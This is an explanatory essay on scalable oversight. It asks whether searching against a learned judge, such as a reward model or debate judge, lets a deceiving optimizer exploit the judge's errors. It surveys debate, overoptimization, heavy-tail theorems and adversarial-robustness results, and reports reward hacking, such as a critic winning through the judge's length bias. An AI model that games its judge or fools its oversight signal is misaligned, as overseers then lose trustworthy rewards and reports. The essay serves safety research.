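# Does searching for a learned judge's mistakes give a deceiver a lasting advantage?

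## The claim that truth wins, and the argument that search defeats it

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. This is difficult when there is no answer key. A program can check the final number in a mathematics problem, but nobody has the correct answer to whether a summary of a 400-page inquiry is fair or whether a piece of code is safe to install. As models improve, the people who commission such work become less able to check it by reading it. Training still needs a reward that reflects how good each output is, and the judge is the model or person whose verdict decides that reward.

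### How a verdict becomes a reward

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the basic loop as the baseline of an experiment at Google DeepMind. A language model receives a mathematics problem and writes a solution. A smaller language model, the judge, reads the solution and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The reward is the share of favourable votes, so six votes out of eight give a reward of 0.75. The training algorithm then adjusts the first model's weights to make highly rewarded solutions more probable, and the loop repeats. Kenton and colleagues had the true answers but kept them out of this training to imitate the case where no true answers exist. They also chose a weak judge deliberately, because a developer might use last year's model to judge this year's. Their judge could solve only about two thirds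 of the problems by itself.

If a wrong solution gets eight votes, the algorithm reinforces it exactly as it would a correct one. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the model gains reward by exploiting the judge's scoring errors instead of doing the task.

Many judges are reward models. People (or another AI) compare pairs of outputs, and a network learns to give the preferred output the higher score. It can then score millions of outputs that no person has read. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes the proxy reward, which is the score that the optimizer trains on, from the gold reward, which is the better measure of quality that the proxy stands for. Nobody observes the gold reward outside the laboratory, so Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of humans and trained smaller ones on its labels, which let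 them measure both scores. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

Search, or optimization pressure, means looking for outputs that the judge scores highly, or training a model to produce them. The simplest form is best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning, which Kenton and colleagues used, changes the model itself, and each step builds on the last.

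Researchers measure how far either method has moved a model by the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. This is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become, and it is measured in nats. If every output had become 1,000 times more probable, the divergence would be about 6.9 nats. For best-of-n, the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n gives 1.8 nats for 16 draws, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000, the largest number that Gao and colleagues tried. They also found that reinforcement learning produces a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is good for comparing two runs of the same method but bad for comparing different methods.

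In consultancy, one model argues to the judge with no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces the term to a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for debate, and notes that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure. Many experiments assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examines "open consultancy", in which the model picks its own answer. This is closer to what happens in training. In debate, two models compete to convince the judge, and each can attack what the other says. If one model's only task is to argue that the proposed answer is wrong, it is called the critic.

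Finally, a judge may be frozen or co-trained. A frozen judge receives no updates while the model optimizes against it. A co-trained judge keeps learning during that process from the outputs the optimization produces. Co-training might correct the judge's mistakes, but only if somebody can identify which of those outputs were bad.

### The 2018 claim

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that a human cannot judge directly. Two debaters see the question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements, then the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. One side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the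 expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point on which the two still disagree, rather than compare every possible destination.

The proposal depends on its stated central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

They expect this because a lie has to fit the facts around it. In one example, Alice and Bob can see a photograph but the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat and that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims it shows a dog, has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice then points out that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. Each claim added to defend a lie gives the honest player something else to challenge. When people at OpenAI played this game informally, the honest player usually won. The paper also includes a theorem that,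 with ideal play, a debate can settle questions far harder than any the judge could check alone.

The only machine experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a frozen classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and each had to declare its digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, offers the intuition that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie.

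When the judge saw random pixels, its errors had no obvious pattern. The liar's successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, so its search had found places where this judge was weak. Irving and colleagues suspect that a rule of the game caused the clustering. Players could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest player could not show black where an 8 would have white. That explanation is probably right, and most exploitable errors similarly have some local cause that the designers notice afterwards.

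Irving and colleagues wrote that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical matter. The announcement stated that debate does not try to address adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone chooses so that a learned model misclassifies them. Later the same year, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked whether the claim would hold beyond easily checked facts, or against debaters with superior persuasive skill. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) similarly distinguished questions such as the solution of a system of equations, where the most convincing answer is also the most accurate, from questions such as which immigration policy is better, where a compelling lie may win. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists exploitation of the judge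 among the unsolved problems of training by debate.

### The argument from search

The counterargument starts from the exclusion in that announcement. To a judge, a convincing falsehood *is* an adversarial example, and an optimizer that earns its reward from the verdict is a machine for finding them. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. A learned judge of limited capacity errs somewhere.
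2. The optimizer earns its reward from the verdict, whether or not the verdict is true.
3. The space of possible outputs is so large that it contains a great many of the judge's errors.
4. Practical amounts of search find them.
5. Retraining the judge removes the errors that somebody has found and leaves the supply of others.

The conclusion is that the deceiver keeps its advantage. A deceiver here is any optimizer that gains when the judge accepts a false or bad output. It doesn't need intentions, so gradient descent can be one.

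Hardly anyone disputes the first premise as stated, but the errors that matter are those that rank a bad output above the good ones. A judge that is sometimes too harsh on good work gives a deceiver little to use. Gao and colleagues give an example of an error that matters. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model will learn to score longer answers higher without limit. This does no harm until an optimizer produces answers longer than any in the data.

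Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, illustrate the second premise with a parable. One mother brings up her child to care about working hard. Another brings up her child to care about whatever she would *rate* as working hard. The two children behave alike at first. But the second mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and without noticing it she gives higher ratings to plans that involve being near the gym. As her child gets better at predicting her ratings, he spends less time on homework and more near the gym. The essay covers only agents whose own motive is a high rating, and explicitly excludes networks that merely learn from graded examples. The argument from search doesn't depend on that motive, because training raises the probability of whatever scored well, so a model can drift towards overrated behaviour without reasoning about ratings.

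The third premise is that there are many texts the judge would wrongly approve. A vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces allows 10^500 different texts of 100 pieces each. If the judge wrongly approved only one text in 10^50, there would still be 10^450 such texts. In the discussion below the essay, one commenter doubted that a domain's open-endedness affects how easily an actor can fool its grader. Turner replied that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length and that more can happen in longer plans. Counting shows that many errors exist, but not that anyone can find them, since blind sampling at one in 10^50 would almost certainly never find one.

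The argument therefore depends mostly on its fourth premise. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a model's ordinary outputs is false and would outscore all its honest ones. Best-of-n with 1,000 draws then has about a 10% chance of including such an output, and with 60,000 draws the chance is 99.8%. Turner and Baker cite the "optimizer's curse", which means that picking the highest-rated of n options selects more strongly for overestimates as n grows. They concede that the curse varies in severity. A person choosing among three research projects may pass over the most promising one because of a bad mood, without terrible consequences. Reinforcement learning differs from both cases because it does not rely on drawing a high-scoring false output by chance. It can move from a slightly overrated output to a more overrated one, and so reach texts that the starting model would practically never have written.

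An older essay, *Nearest unblocked strategy*, contains the core of the fifth premise. In its example, designers tell an AI to make people happy, find it administering heroin, and forbid heroin. The AI then moves to the most similar thing that the prohibition does not cover, perhaps another chemical. The essay lists conditions for this to recur, and the premise can fail if any of them is not met. The optimizer must really be searching. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the solutions similar to a bad one, as one could in noughts and crosses. The system must also lack a full grasp of what its designers value, because if it had that grasp, a single instruction would cover every variant.

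So the fifth premise depends on how well a correction generalizes. Adversarial training means training a model on the inputs that an attacker finds against it, and repeating this as the attacker finds new ones. If each round corrects the judge on only one text, the attacker will practically never run out of others. If each round corrects it on a whole family of tricks, the attacker may run out, or may need so much search to find the next trick that it is not worthwhile. Turner and Baker are pessimistic. They argue that grading would not remain the easier job as actor and grader grow more capable together, because an actor that knows how the grader works can aim its proposals at the weak points. This is a reasoned guess about whether the grader can keep up, and the speed at which each side improves can be measured.

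### What the subset inequality proves

One part of the argument is a matter of logic. Let O be the set of all outputs that a model could produce, T the honest ones among them, and J(x) the judge's score for output x. Let t be the honest output with the highest score. Since T is a subset of O, t also belongs to O, and the best score in O therefore cannot be lower than J(t):

max J over O ≥ max J over T.

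(For infinite sets, "max" means the least upper bound.) For any judge, a player who may say anything can do at least as well as a player who may say only true things.

The inequality proves less than it seems to, because it also holds for a perfect judge, where its two sides are equal and the freedom to lie gains the deceiver nothing. Let F be the set of dishonest outputs, everything in O outside T. The deceiver gains only if max J over F is strictly greater than max J over T, meaning that some falsehood outscores the best available truth. The inequality doesn't establish whether such a falsehood exists. OpenAI's intuition about pixels amounts to a guess that it usually does not.

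*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* explains how a deceiver could keep an advantage even over a judge that has learned all it can. In its experiments, the judge sees four of an image's 36 cells, and the agent names whichever class the judge will end up scoring highest. Training on true labels lowers the judge's scores for false claims, but only where the visible cells are enough to show that a claim is false. A small network that sees four cells cannot detect every false claim, so some still score higher than the truth. Training stops with these errors in place because no small change to the judge would improve its results.

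Adding an opponent changes the quantity that each side maximizes. The score now depends on both the answer a and the reply b, and an answer is worth its score after the most damaging reply, the minimum of J(a, b) over all b. The inequality still holds, because a player free to choose any a does at least as well as one who must choose an honest a. Proponents of debate hope that the minimum falls much further for lies than for truths, so that the best a is an honest one. This requires the damaging replies to be mostly sound, but the opponent can also search for the judge's errors.

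### Winning lies and meaningless verdicts

Honest players can exploit a judge too. If the judge gives higher scores to long or confident answers, a true answer can be long and sound confident. T includes every true output, even those with padding and flattery that the judge rewards, so search raises the best honest score along with the best dishonest one.

In the extreme case, search has gone so far that an output's score depends only on the judge's quirks, which affect true and false outputs alike. The probability that the winner is honest then equals the honest share of the outputs searched. In a debate over a yes-or-no question, where each side has about as many outputs to try, that probability is about one half. For an open question with one right answer and 99 wrong ones, all equally available, it is one in a hundred. If the model mostly told the truth before the search began, the winner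 is still honest most of the time. In all three cases, being false gives an output no advantage, and the verdict carries no information about which outputs are true.

Kenton and colleagues saw something like this in preliminary runs. With no limit on length, their critic's objections grew longer and longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long text. The critic was winning against right and wrong solutions alike, so its wins no longer depended on the truth. The researchers think training by debate will probably lead to hacking of the judge by default unless designers restrict the players, and they limited each critique to 150 words or fewer.

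A meaningless verdict is a problem for anyone who wants a trustworthy training signal, but it calls for a different remedy than a lasting advantage for the deceiver. The deceiver has a lasting advantage only if falsehoods are better than truths at triggering the judge's errors. One can argue for a skew in either direction. The deceiver has more claims to choose from because it isn't bound by the facts, but any competent judge will give some weight to the facts the honest player can present. The five premises don't establish which side the skew favors.

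### Gleave's statement of the case

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, gave the fullest early statement of the argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The essay divides most plans for making AI safe into a main system, which acts in the world, and helper systems, such as judges, which train or check it. Gleave's best guess was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit any contemporary machine learning system that did a non-trivial task, and Gleave knew of none that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. The evidence came from a decade of attacks on image classifiers, from language models, and from a superhuman Go program that had lost to a far weaker opponent. Robust accuracy, the usual measure for classifiers, is the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within set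 limits. It lagged well behind accuracy on unaltered images.

The essay then asks which plans *reward* the main system for exploiting its helper. Its ratings, which Gleave labels subjective, are these:

| Plan | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, including debate | Medium | High | High |
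| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation of a model that consults copies of itself, repeated | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools that only test or inspect | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive column matters most. When the helper's score is the training signal, training rewards the main system for fooling the helper. A main system that only imitates demonstrations gains nothing by fooling anyone, but its ability is limited to around the human level. An auditing tool is safer as long as nobody trains on its output, but if developers adjust the training run and try again after each failed audit, some of the pressure to fool the tool returns. The essay gives debate the same ratings as a plain reward model, which seems too quick because it doesn't separately analyze how an opponent might help the judge. It grants that scalable oversight can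 guard against tricks on the human, but objects that some outputs may fool both the human and the oversight process.

Gleave is less absolute about retraining than the fifth premise is. A judge that learns during training can correct its mistakes fairly easily, as long as the humans who supply the corrections are not fooled too. The danger is that the main system may find exploits faster than people can label them. Reward models of the time still gave high scores to some gibberish even after repeated retraining. Gleave also suggests resetting the main system to an earlier checkpoint from time to time and continuing to train it against the current judge. The judge would then only have to resist attacks that had fooled it before.

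Gleave's subjective probabilities were 20% that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, 45% that they would solve it afterward, and 35% that they never would. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe, even if an attacker can always cheat an AI out of an extra 10% in a trade. The case for a solution after transformative AI rests on money, automated research, and the history of cryptography, where codebreakers kept pace with codemakers for decades until the codemakers gained the advantage. The case for "never" is that progress in machine learning tends to help both attackers and defenders.

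These are one group's estimates from early 2023. They concern robustness in general, so we can learn little from them about a judge helped by the deceiver's opponent. The essay also warns that most work on adversarial examples studied settings very different from those that matter for supervising AI. Gleave's more recent writing is consistent with the main argument. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that researchers still consistently get round the safeguards on deployed models, and that companies can usually fix a flaw once they learn of it.

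## Theorems on why a judge's errors exist and can be reached

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a fraction e of false outputs, and a deceiver submits n independent ones. All n fail with probability (1 − e)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 63% with 1,000 tries and 99.995% with 10,000. This formula generalizes the earlier best-of-n estimates and is the simplest support for the fourth premise, that practical amounts of search find the judge's errors.

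### What independence hides

The formula assumes that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real tries on one question resemble each other. If 1,000 outputs are ten wrong answers in various wordings, and the judge responds only to the answer, the chance of success is about 1%. The error rate also differs between questions. Suppose the judge never errs on half of the questions and accepts 0.2% of falsehoods on the other half. The average is still 0.1%, but 1,000 tries succeed on only 43% of questions, and no number of tries can raise that above 50%.

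The formula also ignores honest outputs, which the judge accepts too. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of models that train on their own mathematical solutions, supplies the missing piece with Bayes' theorem. Let a be the probability that the model's answer is right, and suppose that the judge accepts every right answer and a fraction e of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

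(1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e).

With e still at 0.001, only 0.1% of accepted answers are wrong if the model is right half the time, but 91% are wrong if it is right once in 10,000 tries. On a question that hard, ten tries yield an accepted answer only about 1% of the time, so the judge usually rejects all ten and little harm follows. With 10,000 tries, an accepted answer is almost certain, and it is wrong nine times out of ten. The judge is no worse than before, but the extra search has usually replaced "no acceptable answer" with a wrong answer that the judge approved.

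*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in programming tasks graded by human-written tests. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later passes came mostly from hard tasks, where a passing program was more likely to contain a hidden bug. Once the researchers penalized such bugs, additional attempts soon stopped helping and then did harm. Search therefore helps a deceiver most on questions that the model can rarely answer honestly, which are about as hard as the questions scalable oversight is meant for.

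Asking the judge several times only removes errors that vary from one reading to the next. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a majority vote accepts more wrong answers than a single reading. Suppose that 60% of wrong answers each fool the judge on 75% of readings, and that the other 40% each fool it on 5%. A single reading accepts 47% of wrong answers. A majority vote over many readings accepts 60%, because it accepts every answer that fools the judge more often than not. The example also assumes that 40% of all answers are right and that the judge accepts 90% of those with either method. Repeated reading therefore lowers the share of accepted answers that are right from 56% to 50%.

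In reinforcement learning, a judge's errors can do harm even when a bad output doesn't earn the highest reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyzes policy-gradient training, in which an output becomes more probable when its reward is above the current average. If a bad output's reward lies between that average and the reward of the best output, the model can learn to produce the bad output and keep producing it for a long time. The truth still scores higher than the falsehood in this case, so the error causes a delay but doesn't give the deceiver a lasting advantage.

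### When the score is value plus error

Yes-or-no verdicts leave out how strongly the judge prefers one output to another. A common model of a graded score is

score = true value + error.

If value and error are independent and Gaussian, each extra point of score brings, on average, var(value) / (var(value) + var(error)) points of true value. If both variances are 1, the best of 1,000 outputs scores about 4.6 above average, of which 2.3 is true value and 2.3 is error. If the error variance is 9 instead, the winner scores about 10.2 above average, of which only 1.0 is true value. The judge badly overestimates the winner in both cases, but the winner is still well above average in true value. So the optimizer's curse doesn't by itself give a deceiver an advantage.

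The result depends on the shape of the error distribution, especially its upper tail, which describes how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is huge, it is usually because one of them is huge. A score far above the rest then almost always comes from an enormous error and provides almost no information about the value.

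To illustrate the difference, suppose half of all outputs are true, with value 1, and half are false, with value 0. The table gives the odds that an output with a given score is true, for four kinds of error.

| Error added by the judge | Odds at score 3 | Odds at score 6 | Odds at score 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 12 to 1 | 245 to 1 | 99,000 to 1 |
| Exponential tail (falls by a factor of 2.7 per point) | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
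| Heavy tail (density falls as the fourth power) | 5.1 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 on true outputs and 2 on false ones | 1 to 1.2 | 1 to 1,500 | 1 to 10^18 |

In the first row, more search makes the winner more likely to be true. In the second, more search stops helping. In the third, the odds that the winner is true return towards even. This is the meaningless verdict that the previous section distinguished from a real advantage for lying. The deceiver gets that advantage only in the last row, where errors have light tails and average zero for both true and false outputs, but vary more on false ones, so almost every extreme score comes from a false output.

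*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of all four cases for best-of-n with bounded values. When the spread of a Gaussian error depends on the value, unlimited search ends at the value with the largest spread. If that value is below average, best-of-n does worse than picking an output at random. In the paper's simulations, this happened with a judge that ranked pairs of outputs correctly 83% of the time.

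Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law "weak" when maximizing the measure is useless for the goal and "strong" when it harms the goal. They proved that which case applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) dropped the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. In one of its examples, large discrepancies occur with low values of the goal, and maximizing the measure drives the goal to its minimum.

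### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

When developers train a model by reinforcement learning against a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model, hoping to stay where the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail if the reward model's error has a heavy tail. For any target score and any KL limit above zero, some model reaches the target within the limit while its outputs are on average no better than the starting model's.

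Suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x³. A score above one million then occurs once in 10^18 outputs. If the model instead produces such an output once in every 10,000 and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by at least 100. The KL divergence from the original model is about 0.0001 × ln(10^14), or 0.003 nats, compared with 0.19 nats for picking the better of two outputs. Users would notice almost nothing, because 9,999 outputs in 10,000 still come from the old distribution.

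Kwa and colleagues proved the opposite for light-tailed error that is independent of value. If value has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises the expected value of the best-scoring model without limit. The same division between heavy-tailed and light-tailed error holds, under slightly stricter conditions on the tails, when one selects outputs above a threshold and raises the threshold.

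They then tested which kind of tail real reward models have. They scored 30,000 sequences of random word-pieces with each of two open models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from an ordinary chat model. The scores looked approximately Gaussian in most tests. Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous, but a chat model's texts are closer to what a developer would start from.

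Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also ran a gradient-guided search for word-piece sequences that Starling would score highly. The search found only modest scores, on sequences that the chat model would practically never write. A deceiving model that used the best of them 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of average score, despite a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model.

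This finding is evidence against the argument from search, at least the version that says enormous errors can be found. The evidence is limited because the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and two models from 2023 can't represent all judges. Also, the theorem shows only that bad models exist within the KL limit. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would be more likely to move far from the starting model than to settle on one of these.

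A developer can also rule out heavy tails by bounding the reward. Kenton and colleagues' judge, for example, could award at most eight votes. But a bound helps only when training depends on the size of the reward. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, as Gui and colleagues point out, so compressing the scores doesn't change which output is chosen.

### Light tails are not enough

Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall as they optimized against their reward model, which is surprising if reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because error and value are not independent. They give an example in which search fails even though the judge is right on average at every level of value, with light tails throughout. The judge scores very good and very bad outputs exactly, and makes Gaussian errors only on middling ones. A very high score then almost always comes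 from a middling output with a large error in its favor, so searching longer eventually stops raising the value of the top-scoring output.

The tail theorems therefore shift the dispute to how a judge's errors relate to truth, which nobody can determine from the overall distribution of scores. Gui and colleagues measured this relationship using answers whose correctness was known. They ranked each prompt's answers by score and compared the top-ranked ones with the average. Best-of-n can get worse with more draws only if higher-scored answers are less often correct somewhere along that ranking. The top of the ranking matters much more than the rest, because with 64 draws the winner comes from the top 1% of outputs nearly half the time. A reward model can therefore have excellent average accuracy and still have a harmful defect among the high-scoring outputs that search selects.

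The experiment covered 13 reward models and five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the top-scored eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer. Three of these reward models lowered the share of correct programs as soon as they were used to choose between answers, and by 32 draws the drop had reached 8, 17 and 17 percentage points. The largest of the three had 340 billion parameters, so size alone had not removed the defect.

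So the harmful relation exists in real judges, but it was the exception here. The test went up to only 32 draws, and a defect confined to the top fraction δ of outputs is unlikely to show up until the number of draws approaches 1/δ. If the defect affects only the top millionth, a developer would have to look at about a million outputs to see it. The paper therefore warns against extending a rising curve beyond the number of draws tested.

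### Errors close to every input

The results so far assume that the judge makes errors and describe how a search would find them. A second group of theorems, mostly from 2018, uses geometry to show that errors can lie close to almost every input even when they are rare.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. The classifier receives a point in 500 dimensions and has to tell which of two concentric spheres it lies on, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3.

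Suppose that a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere, and that all the errors lie in one cap around a pole, where the first coordinate is largest. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is usually small, with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045. The top 1% of a Gaussian starts 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the cap begins where the first coordinate is about 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.104. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so a move of about 0.10 takes it into the cap, whereas two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart.

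An old theorem of geometry extends the result to every classifier with the same error rate, whatever its architecture. Of all error sets of a given size, a cap lies farthest from the average point, so any other arrangement of the same 1% would be closer. The underlying effect, which mathematicians call concentration of measure, is that in many dimensions nearly all of a sphere lies close to any set that isn't extremely small.

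Better accuracy helps surprisingly little. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in 20 million increases the distance only from 0.10 to about 0.24. This matched the experiments, in which one network made no errors on 20 million random test points, yet a gradient search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

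This supports the first premise, that a learned judge errs somewhere, and part of the fourth, since an ordinary search found errors that 20 million random tests had missed. But one judge in the same study had no errors at all. It was a network that adds up squares of the inputs, a form better suited to the spheres, and it was trained on unlimited fresh data. When trained on only a million examples, this type of network again made no errors on 20 million test points, although 325 of its 500 internal coefficients were outside the range that perfect accuracy requires. When training started from a perfect solution, errors appeared within 1,000 steps, because training lowers the average loss and may raise the worst case.

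Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the geometry to images, treated as points in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. With 3,072 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, two random points are about 23 apart. If a class of images is spread evenly over this cube and the classifier gives the class's label to at most half of the cube, all but 0.03% of the class is either misclassified or within distance 1 of a point given a different label.

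The bound depends heavily on the assumption that images are spread evenly. It weakens in proportion to how densely the images cluster, and in this example it guarantees nothing once the peak density exceeds about 3,400 times the uniform density. Real images cluster much more tightly than that, since neighbouring pixels usually match. Larger changes allow more clustering, but nobody can calculate the limit for natural images because their true density is unknown. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is ill-posed. They also note that a classifier could escape by answering "don't know" on most of the cube, or because its errors exist but are too hard to compute.

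Gilmer and colleagues tested their explanation on real data and found it insufficient. For handwritten digits, they constructed an error set that covered 1% of images and lay at an average distance of 6.59. A standard network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. So geometry permits a much more robust digit classifier than ordinary training produced. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly presents the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that does not rule out robustness on real images.

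Text is made of discrete symbols, and the closest result concerns strings of bits. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) describes a theorem by which an attacker who may flip on the order of √n bits in a string of n can raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50%. For strings of 10,000 bits, about 116 flips are enough. The theorem assumes all strings are equally likely, and almost all of them would be gibberish if read as text.

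More fundamentally, these theorems describe a different situation from the judge's. They limit the attacker to small changes because they were developed to explain why a slightly altered photograph of a cat gets another label. A deceiver who writes free text can submit anything, which makes an error easier to reach. But a small change to a text can also change whether it is true. If the deceiver adds "not" to a false sentence and the judge then accepts it, the judge has made no error. The geometry also applies to true outputs, so if nearly every false output has a higher-scoring neighbour, nearly every true output probably has one too. The theorems don't establish which side's neighbour scores higher.

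### The price of a robust judge in data and parameters

Even where a robust judge is possible, it may need more training data than an accurate one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two classes of points in d dimensions, spread with Gaussian noise around opposite centers. One labelled example is enough to classify 99% of new points correctly. Any learning method needs on the order of √d examples, apart from a logarithmic factor, to classify them correctly when an attacker may shift every coordinate by a small fixed amount.

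An example shows where the gap comes from. Let d be 10,000, let each coordinate of a center be +1 or −1, and let the noise on each coordinate have a standard deviation of 5. A classifier that uses one example as its template adds up the weak agreement between template and input on each of the 10,000 coordinates. The noise mostly cancels in this sum, leaving a typical margin of 10,000 in favour of the right class. But the template itself is mainly noise, with entries that average about 4 in size, and an attacker can shift every input coordinate against the sign of the matching template entry. A shift of only 0.25 per coordinate changes the total by about 10,000, which removes the margin. If the template is instead the average of 100 examples, its entries shrink to about 1 in size and a shift of 0.25 removes only a quarter of the margin.

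The factor of √d is 100 here, which is a large increase in data but hardly prohibitive. The gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where every coordinate is either +1 or −1, Schmidt and colleagues showed that the gap disappears if the classifier first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values. These results support the first premise for judges with just enough data to be accurate. They also imply that more data, or a suitable design, can remove these particular errors.

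Robustness also requires more parameters than fitting the training examples does. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a model's output can change as its input changes. If a judge's constant is small, a small change to the input can't turn rejection into acceptance. They proved that when a model with p parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions, its Lipschitz constant is at least √(nd/p), up to constants and logarithmic factors. A smooth fit therefore requires about n × d parameters, although about n are enough to fit the examples.

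The proof is a counting argument. In many dimensions, a smooth function is almost constant over most of the space, for the same reason that a cap of the sphere is close to almost every point. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L therefore matches a random label with probability at most about e^(−d/L²), and matches n of them with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit all n labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

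In a speculative application of the law, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust classifier for ImageNet, a standard set of 14 million photographs, would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers had trained robustly for that task had between 100 million and 1 billion. The law also applies to a small model trained to imitate a large smooth one, so a developer can't obtain a robust small judge by compressing a robust large one.

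The law has three conditions that a judge might not meet. The training labels must contain noise and the model must fit some of that noise, so the law doesn't apply if training stops before then. The parameters must stay within a reasonable size. And the inputs must have the concentration property that spheres and Gaussian distributions have. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that without this last property, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. Other results broaden the law, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists an extension to the loss functions commonly used for classification.

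The law supports the argument from search by giving a reason to expect sharp jumps somewhere in the scores of a small judge that has closely fitted noisy preferences. It doesn't show that the jumps lie near outputs a model would write, or that they favour falsehoods. It also gives the defender some hope, because the obstacle shrinks as p grows.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies a classic result from economics, that employees neglect the parts of their job their employer doesn't measure. It argues that reward hacking is inevitable whenever the evaluation covers fewer dimensions of quality than the true goal has. This supports the second premise, that the optimizer follows the verdict and not the truth. The argument is persuasive about neglect, such as code that passes its tests but is hard to maintain, but less informative about lies, because a judge that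 measures even one thing a lie gets wrong will still count that against it.

### Robust judges that exist but can't be found

The fifth premise, that retraining never exhausts the errors, would be strongest if no feasible training could produce a robust judge even where one exists. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a task with this property. It lists four possible explanations for why every known classifier was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers haven't yet found the right method.

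One argument against the data explanation is a general theorem. If a robust classifier exists within a known set of candidates, the number of examples needed to find it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Each example eliminates a share of the bad candidates, so even 2^d candidates require only about d examples. But the method compares all the candidates, which could take longer than the age of the universe.

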